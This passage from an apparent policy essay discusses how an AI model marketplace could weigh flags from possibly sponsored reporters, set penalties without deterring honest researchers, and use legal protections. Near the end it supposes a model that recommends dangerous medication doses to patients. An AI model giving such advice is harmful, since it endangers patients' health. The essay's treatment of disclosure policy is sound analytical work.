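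The questions should be about the report itself, because many good researchers, including those at METR and FAR.AI, have some connection to an AI company. A rule that treated every such tie as proof of a hidden sponsor would cover most qualified people. A sponsored finding can also be correct, as the MedSec case showed.

Proxies are also less useful to A if the marketplace won't suspend a whole model over an unreproduced report, no matter who files it, except in an emergency. The consultant's apparent independence might then get the report read sooner, but it would not get B suspended.

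### How penalties silence honest reporters

Fear of legal action discourages security researchers. In a survey that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published in 2016, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. The respondents had chosen to take part and were describing what they might do, so the survey is good evidence of widespread worry but can't show how many flaws went unreported.

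Trusted flaggers also worry about legal risk. One told Sekwenz and colleagues that platforms facing a lawsuit need to discredit its evidence, and that "we're making ourselves vulnerable, working for free". Another organisation has a second person check everything it reports. Legal risk may improve some reports this way, but the extra checking takes up more of a small group's time.

The worse a missed danger is, the fewer honest reports a penalty can deter before it does more harm than good. In the earlier example, the marketplace received ten true flags and 45 false ones, and a missed danger was nine times as bad as a wrong suspension. If a wrong suspension counts as one unit of harm, a penalty that stopped all 45 false flags would prevent 45 units, but each true flag it deterred would add nine. It would do more harm than good if it deterred more than five of the ten honest reporters. If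 it stopped only nine false flags, deterring a single honest reporter would cancel the benefit.

Legal protection can reduce this loss. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing her account, so Longpre and colleagues want AI developers to promise protection themselves. The EU's whistleblower directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information and for anyone who retaliates against whistleblowers or brings vexatious lawsuits against them.

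The marketplace could adopt both halves of that rule. It would penalise A only for a flag that A knew was false or misleading, and it would penalise B for threatening someone who had reported in good faith. An honest mistake would count as one rejected flag on the reporter's record, with no other penalty. A reporter who was repeatedly careless would have to submit more paperwork with the next report.

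It is hard to prove that an accuser knew its claim was false, as the cases under section 512(f) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act show. The details that A must declare with its flag would help, because B's logs may show that A gave a false number of attempts.

The marketplace should determine whether patients are in danger before it judges A's conduct. If A invented its transcripts but the rerun shows that B's model does recommend dangerous doses, the marketplace should block those recommendations and keep A's deposit.
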